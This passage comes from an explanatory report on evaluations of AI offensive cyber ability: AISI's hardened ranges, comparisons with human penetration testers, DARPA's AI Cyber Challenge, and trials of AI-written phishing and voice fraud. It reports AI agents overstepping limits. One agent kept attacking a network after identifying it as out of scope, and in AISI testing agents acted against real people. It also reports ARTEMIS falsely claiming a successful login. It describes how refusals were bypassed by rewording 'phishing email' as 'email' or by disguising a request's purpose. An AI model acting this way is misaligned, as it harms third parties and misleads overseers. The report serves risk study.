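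In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to read much into such differences. A model with a true success rate of 40% would have about a 38% chance of three or fewer successes and about a 17% chance of six or more. The industrial range provided better evidence that the newer version had improved.

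### An industrial site

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. An intruder must first get through ordinary office-type systems to reach them. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in those office-type systems, so, as AISI pointed out, its failure is not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower either.

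The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, weeks after AISI had reported that the earlier version could not. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best systems can do, so a published score may be out of date even if the model's name has not changed.

As in most tests on known flaws, nobody defended either range. Success therefore shows that a model can take over a small, neglected network once it has access. Some real organisations have networks like this, but well-protected ones do not.

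### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder test, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps and that the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

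The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for managing accounts. Administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated workstation. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run software that looks for malicious activity. The builders also used threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might get in and designing against it.

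AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes no deliberately planted route through the network, which is the biggest change from the earlier ranges. Unlike the builders of The Last Ones, those of Zero Energy did not know that a solution existed. If every model had failed, nobody could have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

Each agent started on a Linux machine with security tools and access to the network, but no login credentials or internet access. Its only instruction was to gain control of the research section's Windows machines by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password. AISI had reason to block internet access, because agents in another of its tests had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, as AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August.

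GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes. Even so, 12 out of 12 is a very different result from 3 out of 10, and AISI considers this network significantly harder.

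GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Most headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared passing a test with making one when it set those five hours against the five months spent building the test. AISI has not published a time for human experts on Zero Energy.

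The agents' methods were also new to AISI. On its earlier ranges, models had mostly applied known techniques. On Zero Energy, both Astra models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

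### What made the attack easier

AISI switched off the protections against cyber misuse that OpenAI applies in public use. When OpenAI tested these protections with prompts designed to get around them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating the Zero Energy attack would take many requests from an account that OpenAI may be monitoring, so the 8.5% that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse is not the chance that a member of the public could do it. The range result applies more directly to people who have a less restricted version, such as OpenAI's own staff, the security professionals it approves, or anyone who steals the model.

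Zero Energy's protective software ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, followed up on its warnings. A typical run took 15 hours, which would give a security team at a real company time to notice the intruder and cut it off. Small companies often have no such team, or none at night. In Irregular's exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, which suggests that models have improved less at hiding than at attacking. AISI draws no conclusion about whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

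AISI intended the agents to break in through the company's outward-facing machines, but a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach protected internal services directly. Although they still had no password, their position resembled that of an intruder who already has a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore closer to an internal penetration test than an external one, and is weak evidence that the models can get into a hardened network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

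The network also lacked some things a real company would have. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well on simulated machines. The systems had only the security updates available before September 2026. The range had no cloud services, no old and forgotten equipment, and no employees. These last differences could make a real network either harder or easier to attack, since a larger network has more places to get lost but also more weak points, including employees an attacker can deceive.

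Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, since "hardened" has no agreed threshold and Zero Energy had a disabled protection and an accidental opening. But it means that the 12 out of 12 result on one network should not be generalized to all hardened networks.

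AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human direction could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker, who could take over whenever the agent got stuck.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a top tier called "Critical". A model reaches this tier for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human involved. It also reaches the tier if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

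OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one tier below "Critical". It could not rule out a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and it later rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at its launch in November. Constantin reports that AISI's results support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

That support applies to the second way of qualifying, because the agents received only a goal and found their own route through a network that its builders had tried to secure. Zero Energy cannot establish whether the agents qualify in the first way, which requires exploits for many real critical systems. Tests on the next version of the range should show how much the setup error helped the agents, and therefore how strong the support is.

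Because of the rating, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky security work than the version AISI tested. Thesis9 reports that only approved users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme can get a version that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI continues to monitor those users.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic security standards, though it expects that defenders could detect many such attacks. It does not take AISI's results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

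The NCSC advises organisations to take anything off the internet that does not need to be there, and to patch what remains within hours rather than days. It also advises them to replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they cannot patch or monitor. It considers cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

Little of this advice follows from Zero Energy, because the setup error let the agents skip the internet-facing machines. The experiments on exploits made from patches better support patching within hours, since some of those exploits took less than a day to make. Zero Energy is a stronger argument for monitoring activity inside the network, where the agents worked unobserved.

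The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable skill during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months behind the best closed models. AISI's earlier warning also applies here, because a lag measured on ordinary improvements may not hold for an unusually large one. If the forecast is right, organisations have months to prepare, and safeguards on closed models will matter less once open-weight models reach that level.

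### Missing tools and poor planning

A year or two earlier, agents failed on much easier networks. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines for *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not carry out the attacks on their own, even with the best prompting methods then available.

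The researchers then added Incalmo, software that sits between the model and the network. The model picks a general action, such as scanning a network or taking over a machine, and Incalmo turns it into exact commands. With Incalmo, models achieved at least some of their goals on nine of the ten networks, and even small models achieved all of their goals on five. Many of the earlier failures must therefore have come from incorrect commands, since the same generation of models did much better once Incalmo wrote the commands. However, a short menu of actions also makes planning easier, so the experiment does not fully separate planning errors from command errors.

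*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reviews 28 systems and tests five. Some failures came from missing tools or inadequate instructions, and better engineering fixed those. Others persisted even with good tools because the agents could not judge how hard a line of attack would be, so they spent too long on unpromising ones and ran out of working memory before finishing. The study finds that this weakness depended little on which model ran the agent.

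Later results suggest that last finding was too pessimistic. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could carry out multi-stage attacks on networks of dozens of machines using standard open-source tools, whereas its earlier models had needed a custom toolkit. The two models in Happe and Cito's *Cochise* took over a whole practice network in most runs with only a small scaffold. By contrast, some of Erdem's weaker agents declared the job finished too early on a single machine, a failure that extra tools would not have fixed.

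On Zero Energy, the Astra models largely solved the tool problem by building or repairing what they needed. Poor planning is harder to rule out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took almost three times as long as its fastest, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long again to reach the same goal. The models probably spent some of that time on dead ends. An agent that plans badly can still score 100% on a range, where a dead end uses only time and tokens, but on a defended network each failed attempt also gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

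## AI compared with human professionals

AISI's cyber ranges have at most an estimate of how long a person would need to complete them, so they cannot show how the models compare with professional penetration testers. That comparison requires a study in which professionals and AI agents attack the same systems under the same rules.

### Ten professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents penetration-test the live computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which were accessible only through a private connection. Each professional received a student-level account and $2,000, and worked for up to ten hours.

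The researchers tested six existing agents and built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises others, gives each a separate target and passes their findings to a module that checks them before submission. One version used only GPT-5, while a mixed version used Claude Sonnet 4 for the individual targets and a rotating set of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models as supervisor.

Each valid finding earned between 1 point (useful information) and 8 points (a critical flaw) for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. A critical flaw with 3 points for detection and 5 for exploitation was worth 16 points (8 + 3 + 5) if exploited and 10 (8 + 3 − 1) if only confirmed.

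A professional came first with 111.4 points. The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine people, and the GPT-5 version came seventh with 53.2. If only severity points counted, the winner would drop to fourth and the mixed version would still be second.

A larger share of the agents' findings were false than of the professionals'. Nine of the mixed version's 11 findings were valid (82%), compared with six of 11 for the GPT-5 version (55%) and 69 of 71 for the professionals (97%). In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

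The study's best-known cost figure, $18 an hour, is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The mixed version, which came second, cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Over ten hours, that works out at about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the mixed version and $87 for the average professional. The agents' figures leave out the wages of the researcher who watched each run and could stop it.

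The professionals and ARTEMIS each found flaws that the other missed. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS could not work with the page's graphical interface, so it reported some minor faults there and moved on. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals broke into. Modern browsers refused to open the server's page, but the agents worked from the command line. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all four at least once, so it had missed them mostly because it failed to notice them rather than because it lacked the skill to exploit them.

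The scaffold also made a large difference. In a simpler scaffold, GPT-5 scored only 19.4, the lowest of any agent that found anything. Three of the six existing agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled while mapping the network. Yet GPT-5 scored almost the same on the Cybench puzzles in the simpler scaffold (45.9%) as in ARTEMIS (48.6%), so the puzzle scores did not reflect the difference between scaffolds on a real network. He et al. conclude from 81 papers that such puzzles also tend to overstate real-world ability.

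The conditions favoured every attacker, human or AI, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests, and each version of ARTEMIS competed only once.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the successor to its 2016 contest, had no human competitors, but the machines did work that people normally do, finding and repairing flaws in real open-source software. Seven of the 42 original teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and that each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on earlier ones.

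All seven systems combined fuzzing with language models. Fuzzers struggle when a program accepts only input in a strict format, so six teams had a model read the code and write small scripts that produced well-formed starting inputs. Five teams also had a model write inputs meant to trigger a particular flaw. If such an input failed, the system gave it to the fuzzer, which might alter it enough to cause a crash. Three systems also gave the model a record of which code the fuzzer had reached. Once a system found a crash, a model wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program, tried the crashing input again and usually ran the project's own tests.

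Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary fuzzing alone on the same flaws to see what the models added. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The models helped most when they could see which lines of code had just changed, or when an input had to meet conditions that random changes rarely satisfy.

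Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, so some accounts quote lower percentages. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them with patches.

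DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of each success, not each flaw found, and a single flaw could yield several successes: an input that triggers it, a patch, a correct verdict on a report about it, and a correct grouping of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $4,500 for each of the 79 planted and unplanted flaws. This overstates the cost for one system working alone, because several teams often paid to find the same flaw.

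The final scores are weak evidence of which system was best at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom were on the winning team, attribute most of the gap to reliability. The systems in second and third place stopped scoring partway through the competition, probably because one project filled their disks.

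Patches were also harder to check than flaws. When Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general patching agents, experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, although all of them had passed the automatic checks. Some patches stopped the crash without repairing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The top two teams' systems did better in the final, where about 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

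### After the contest

All seven teams released their code, but few outsiders could use it. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (March 2026) found that the systems still depended on a cloud setup that the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues adapted it to run without the cloud and found ten new bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

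The teams had more success with their own systems. DARPA offered them another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. They earned $830,000 of the money. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to adopt the technology. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators saw no need for it, and others could not get permission.

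### XBOW and the HackerOne leaderboard

HackerOne is a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward called a bug bounty. In 2025 an AI tester built by the company XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that the tester then ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, after which XBOW stopped pursuing the ranking.

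The AI tester had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by the time XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* appeared. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and acknowledged another 303, together about 41% of the reports. They had marked 209 reports as merely informative, and 208 were duplicates of earlier reports. Most of the rest were still waiting for a decision. These figures contradict the article's claim that the companies had confirmed every submission.

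XBOW's results are good evidence that the tool could find real flaws in live systems, because the affected companies judged its reports, but much weaker evidence that it was better than the people it outranked. XBOW's staff built software to pick promising targets from hundreds of thousands of candidates, and they reviewed every report before submitting it. The human competitors chose their own targets and hours, and nobody published how much time or money either side spent. A tool that can scan thousands of websites at once can also lead a ranking by finding many flaws that an ordinary tester could have found. Lin and colleagues avoided these problems by giving every participant the same network and counting the same number of hours for each.

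### Professionals working with AI

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Of these, 95% had used a language model for penetration testing in the past year.

Yu and colleagues then ran a controlled trial with 40 testers. They paired the testers by experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair an AI agent, which consisted of the coding scaffold Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated network. Testers with AI averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen testers with AI found flaws on the internal network, compared with three without. However, the highest individual score was 158, by a tester without AI,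 while the best score with AI was 135.

The same agent, working alone, made 22 valid findings, more than the average tester with AI, but did not reach the internal network. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that human direction helps an agent get further into a network. That is plausible, but they ran the agent alone only once. Seven of the 20 testers with AI also failed to reach the internal network, so an agent with the same chance of success would fail about a third of the time.

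Fifteen of the 20 testers who used the AI attacked machines outside the agreed scope, compared with two of those who did not. In one case, the agent suggested a forbidden network, the tester selected it, and the agent carried on after identifying the network as out of scope. On a real job, a mistake like this could mean breaking into another organisation's systems.

Reviewers also had to check 411 claimed findings from the testers with AI, compared with 139 from those without it. They rejected about a quarter of the claims from testers with AI and a fifth of the rest, so most of the extra work came from the number of reports rather than their quality.

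Testers with AI also tended to attack in the same way. Twelve of the 13 who reached the internal network got in through the same application. The testers without AI made 16 findings that no tester with AI made, 11 of them of high or critical severity. If many companies' testers come to rely on the same model, they may all overlook the same flaws.

### Help for beginners

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI made no statistically significant difference and that even people who had it almost never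 solved the harder challenges. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because such a benefit doesn't show up in tasks that almost everyone fails.

Sperisen and colleagues compared people against the AI agents available in April 2026. They conclude that these agents make offensive skills available to far more people, including those without special expertise. But the study compared people against agents, so it does not measure how much a beginner would achieve with an agent.

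Beginners may also be worse at using AI. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that experienced teams did better with agents and less skilled teams did worse, though the teams with agents may have differed from the others in other ways. One possible explanation is that beginners have less knowledge to add to their prompts. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a team that added its own knowledge to its prompts on one challenge got further than any all-AI team. On another challenge, the same team gave the AI only the task description and did no better than the AI alone.

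In November 2026, Greg Otto, a reporter for the news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, used two free models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. The plugin runs on more than 40,000 websites, and an attacker could use the flaw to trick an administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. An outside organisation confirmed the flaw within a day. Otto (2026) writes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* that one of the models had also suggested looking at plugins, where over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities occur. His experience shows that a beginner can now find a real flaw with free tools, but a single anecdote cannot show how often beginners succeed.

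### Speed, cost and skill

The clearest result is that running an agent costs little compared with a tester's pay. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the AI cost about 5% of what participants earned, and participants with the AI made nearly three times as many valid findings as those without it. The full saving is less certain because none of these studies estimated the cost of supervising the agents and checking their reports.

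The evidence on speed comes from short tests. Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of work and Yu and colleagues allowed eight, but a penetration test normally lasts one or two weeks. A short limit probably favours agents, which can examine several machines at once while a person is still learning the layout of the network.

Agents showed more skill than most of the people they faced, but a person working without an agent had the top score in Yu and colleagues' trial, and a professional came first on the university network. Those results may already be out of date. The university study used models from 2025, the later trial used one of DeepSeek's lighter models, and neither included Mythos Preview or the Astra models. It therefore remains unclear whether the best professionals are still ahead of the best AI.

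## Trials of phishing and voice fraud on people

An intruder can also get into a network by deceiving someone who works there. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful link, giving away a password or paying money. Spear phishing is tailored to one person, and voice phishing uses phone calls. Researchers have to test the messages on people, because no program can confirm that a lie works in the way a sanitizer can confirm a memory error.

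### What AI adds to an old trick

Suppose a criminal wants the password of a librarian who runs a local history group. A language model can search the web for the librarian's name, build a profile from the results, and write a history conference invitation that links to a fake login page. If the librarian replies with a question, the model can answer it. With speech software, it can have the conversation by phone, and voice cloning can make it sound like someone the librarian knows.

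People could already research targets and write phishing emails without AI, but slowly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write one email by hand. Their AI tool did the same work for about four cents.

### Deceiving people ethically

In these trials, researchers randomly assign people to receive different messages and count how many in each group click a harmless link or disclose a secret. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more cautious people end up mostly in one group. Participants who expect phishing are more alert, so researchers usually hide part of the study's purpose until a debriefing afterwards. Heiding and colleagues, for example, told their volunteers to expect marketing emails.

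Employers can also include a trial in their regular phishing exercises, where staff do not consent individually. In phone trials, participants may play a role and guard invented secrets. Other studies only survey people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious emails looked, because sending them to the real targets raised ethical concerns. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew the messages were simulated and chose how they would respond. Such surveys show which messages seem convincing, but not how people respond to them while handling their usual email.

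### 101 volunteers in 2024

Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups. In the control group, which received an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%. The sample was large enough to show that the AI emails outperformed the spam, but not that they were as good as the experts' emails. The comparison with the experts was also uneven, because they wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, so some may never have seen their email.

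Companies that sell protection against phishing benefit from alarming figures. One passage by the vendor Brightside AI compares the AI emails' 54% with the control group's 12% but omits the experts' identical 54%. Another vendor, Hoxhunt, told SecurityWeek that AI emails were 31% less effective than its own experts' emails in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. An independent 2026 trial of tailored emails found that those written by people were still more effective.

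### 7,741 university employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized phishing emails during a German university's phishing training. Software searched the web for each employee's email address, and small open-weight models turned the results into a profile and a tailored email, at about three cents per email.

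The tailored AI emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one. A researcher also wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of recipients clicked. The researcher had the same kind of public information as the AI, so the difference probably reflects how well each used it. Czybik and colleagues expect stronger models to do better than theirs.

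The researchers report that tailoring emails almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. They could tailor emails only to people with public information online, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. As a check, they sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information. Click rates in the subgroups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, with a simple average of about 6%. Compared with the average for those people, tailoring raised the click rate about 1.7-fold.

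The personalized emails were less effective on the targets with the longest profiles. Of that third of targets, 6.3% clicked, compared with over 12% of the others. Both groups clicked on generic emails at about the same rate, so general caution does not explain the gap. The models had used fewer details from the long profiles, which made the emails less personal.

All employees received a warning about the exercise a week before it began, and the university trains them regularly. Both the warning and the training probably lowered the click rates. An earlier trial, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), tested emails on roughly 9,000 employees of another university. The emails appeared to come from inside the organisation, and those written by AI worked at least as well as those written by communications professionals.

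### Older adults

Americans over 60 reported more than $7.7 billion in losses to internet crime, according to the FBI's latest annual figures, quoted by Verizon. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of the volunteers (11%) clicked. Most participants received more than one email, so the rate per email was about 4.5%.

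The trial had no group that received emails written by people, so it cannot show whether AI made the deception more effective. Older adults are also vulnerable without AI. Medical Xpress' *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults* (2023) describes a 2023 study in which researchers ran a mock government scam on 644 people with an average age of nearly 86, using letters, emails and live callers. The scam deceived 16.4% of them, according to The Star's *Older people more vulnerable to scams, even when healthy and educated* (2023). Comparing this rate with the AI trial's would not show whether human scammers are more effective, because the mock scam used several channels and counted people who confirmed or disclosed personal details rather than clicks.

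### Phone calls and long conversations

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an AI caller from commercial services. They asked 240 people to play a company secretary and take three calls. In one call, the AI tried to obtain a secret such as a password. Overall, 52% of participants gave it away. The rate was 77% among those who received no warning and 33% among those who received the strongest one. Real employees may guard real secrets more carefully, and the trial had no human callers for comparison.

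In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a call. Across five types of scam, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. The highest rate was 36%, for a cloned voice of a sister in distress. The best AI voices did about as well as human ones. Participants were responding to an imagined situation, and counting "unsure" as compliance raises the rates.

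People were also bad at telling AI voices from human ones. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports in its summary that listeners recognised AI voices about 70% of the time but recognised human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time, so they were suspicious of both. In a survey by the call-protection company Hiya, reported by Telecompetitor, nearly one in three people said they had received an AI-voiced scam call in the past year. The paper's results cast doubt on that figure, because many respondents could not have known whether the voice was AI.

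Heiding and colleagues also estimate that scam calls would lose $27 an hour with a human caller on US wages, but earn $1 to $3 an hour with the three best AI systems. At those earnings, an attacker would need at least 226 days of non-stop calling to recover the cost of building the system. But many scammers do not pay US wages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, mostly survivors of trafficking. AI would save the people running these operations less than it would save an employer paying US wages.

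Gressel and colleagues also tested a longer deception. For a week, 22 participants exchanged texts with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. They trusted the AI more, and 46% (about ten people) complied with a request from it, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. The trial covered only the trust-building stage, which takes up most of the labour in romance scams. In real operations, senior staff then take over and extract the money.

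### How much help models give a fraudster

AISI measured how much a model helps someone plan and carry out a fraud, whereas trials on people test the finished message. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. It divides each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, with two questions per stage. One version of the questions stated the criminal purpose, and another disguised it, for instance as research.

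Researchers ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales: whether they contained material ready to use in a fraud, and whether they offered more than an ordinary web search. On the first scale, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information. On the second, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Only 5.6% of answers contained ready-to-use material, compared with 22.5% for two models whose safety training had been removed. Disguising the purpose of a request raised the average score on the first scale by 0.86 points.

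AISI's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that safety training, rather than capability, determines the risk. The data support the part about safety training but not the part about capability. Both models without safety training were small, so the study cannot show how much help a highly capable model would give without such training.

The low scores also do not mean that safeguards would have prevented the phishing trials. A good phishing email looks like a legitimate one, and in 2024 Heiding and colleagues got past most refusals by asking for an "email" instead of a "phishing email". AISI used fixed questions, but a criminal can keep rephrasing or switch models. Heiding and Lermen found that Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing to write scam messages, while each of the other four models they tested complied with at least one style of request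 70% of the time or more.

### From a click to a loss

None of these trials measured stolen money or a compromised network. Several defences can still prevent a loss after someone clicks, but the evidence for them is uneven.

In the German trial, Czybik and colleagues arranged for their emails to bypass the university's email filter. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. They think defenders could still block such a campaign after spotting a pattern, such as repeated sender names.

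People who click on a phishing link often stop before entering a password. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to university employees between 2016 and 2020. The click rate was 12.5%, and in the campaigns that asked for login details, 3.0% of emails led someone to submit them. Roughly one click in four therefore led to a submitted password, although the two rates cover different sets of campaigns. Multi-factor login, which also requires something like a code from a phone, can make a stolen password useless on its own, but a persuasive caller may be able to obtain the code too.

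The only evidence on payment checks in these trials is an anecdote. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but the bank declined the payment. Office routines can also help stop a scam. Of the 116 participants who did not give Figueiredo's AI caller the secret, 48 put the request off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email.

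Staff can also help detect phishing by reporting it. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that their reports exposed new phishing campaigns quickly. Tailored emails may weaken this defence, because a report about one email is less useful for finding others that look different. The study also found that training people at the moment they click did not make them more resistant to phishing, and could make them more susceptible.

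An attacker may need only one person to click. If 4% of people click, emailing 20 people gives a 56% chance of at least one click, assuming they decide independently. If 10% click, the chance is 88%. With 200 recipients, it is above 99% at either rate. Better emails therefore matter most against small organisations and targeted individuals, while large organisations already had to assume that someone would click.

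### How recent intrusions began

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) shows that email phishing fell from 14% of the security firm's cases in 2024 to 6% in 2025. That share should have grown if AI-written email were already transforming break-ins. Voice phishing rose to 11%, second only to the exploitation of software flaws at 32%. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing was the most common method in attacks on cloud services, at 23%, while exploits accounted for only 6%.

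Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that these shares cover only cases in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in. The shares also come from Mandiant itself, which sells security services. A falling share does not prove that email phishing became rarer or less effective, since other methods may have grown faster. Stolen passwords, which are counted separately, may also have come from earlier phishing.

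The rise in voice phishing is not clear evidence of AI's influence either. The reported shares do not separate AI callers from human ones, and two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, were behind much of the voice phishing in the cloud cases. Mandiant says in its full report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), that it does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

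Simulated phishing by phone and text had click rates 40% higher than simulated phishing by email, according to TelcoNews's explanation of a Verizon figure. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, announces in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that the success of "mobile social engineering" is up 40%, which sounds like growth over time. The difference between channels is a reason to include calls and texts in staff training, but it does not show whether AI made them more convincing. Verizon's data also end in October 2025, so they cannot show what the models of 2026 have changed.

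## New flaws found in real software

In the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers got in through software flaws more often than through any kind of deception. AI systems now find such flaws before anyone has reported them, which is stronger evidence of skill than a benchmark score.

A model may remember the solution to a benchmark task, but it cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had written about. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs.

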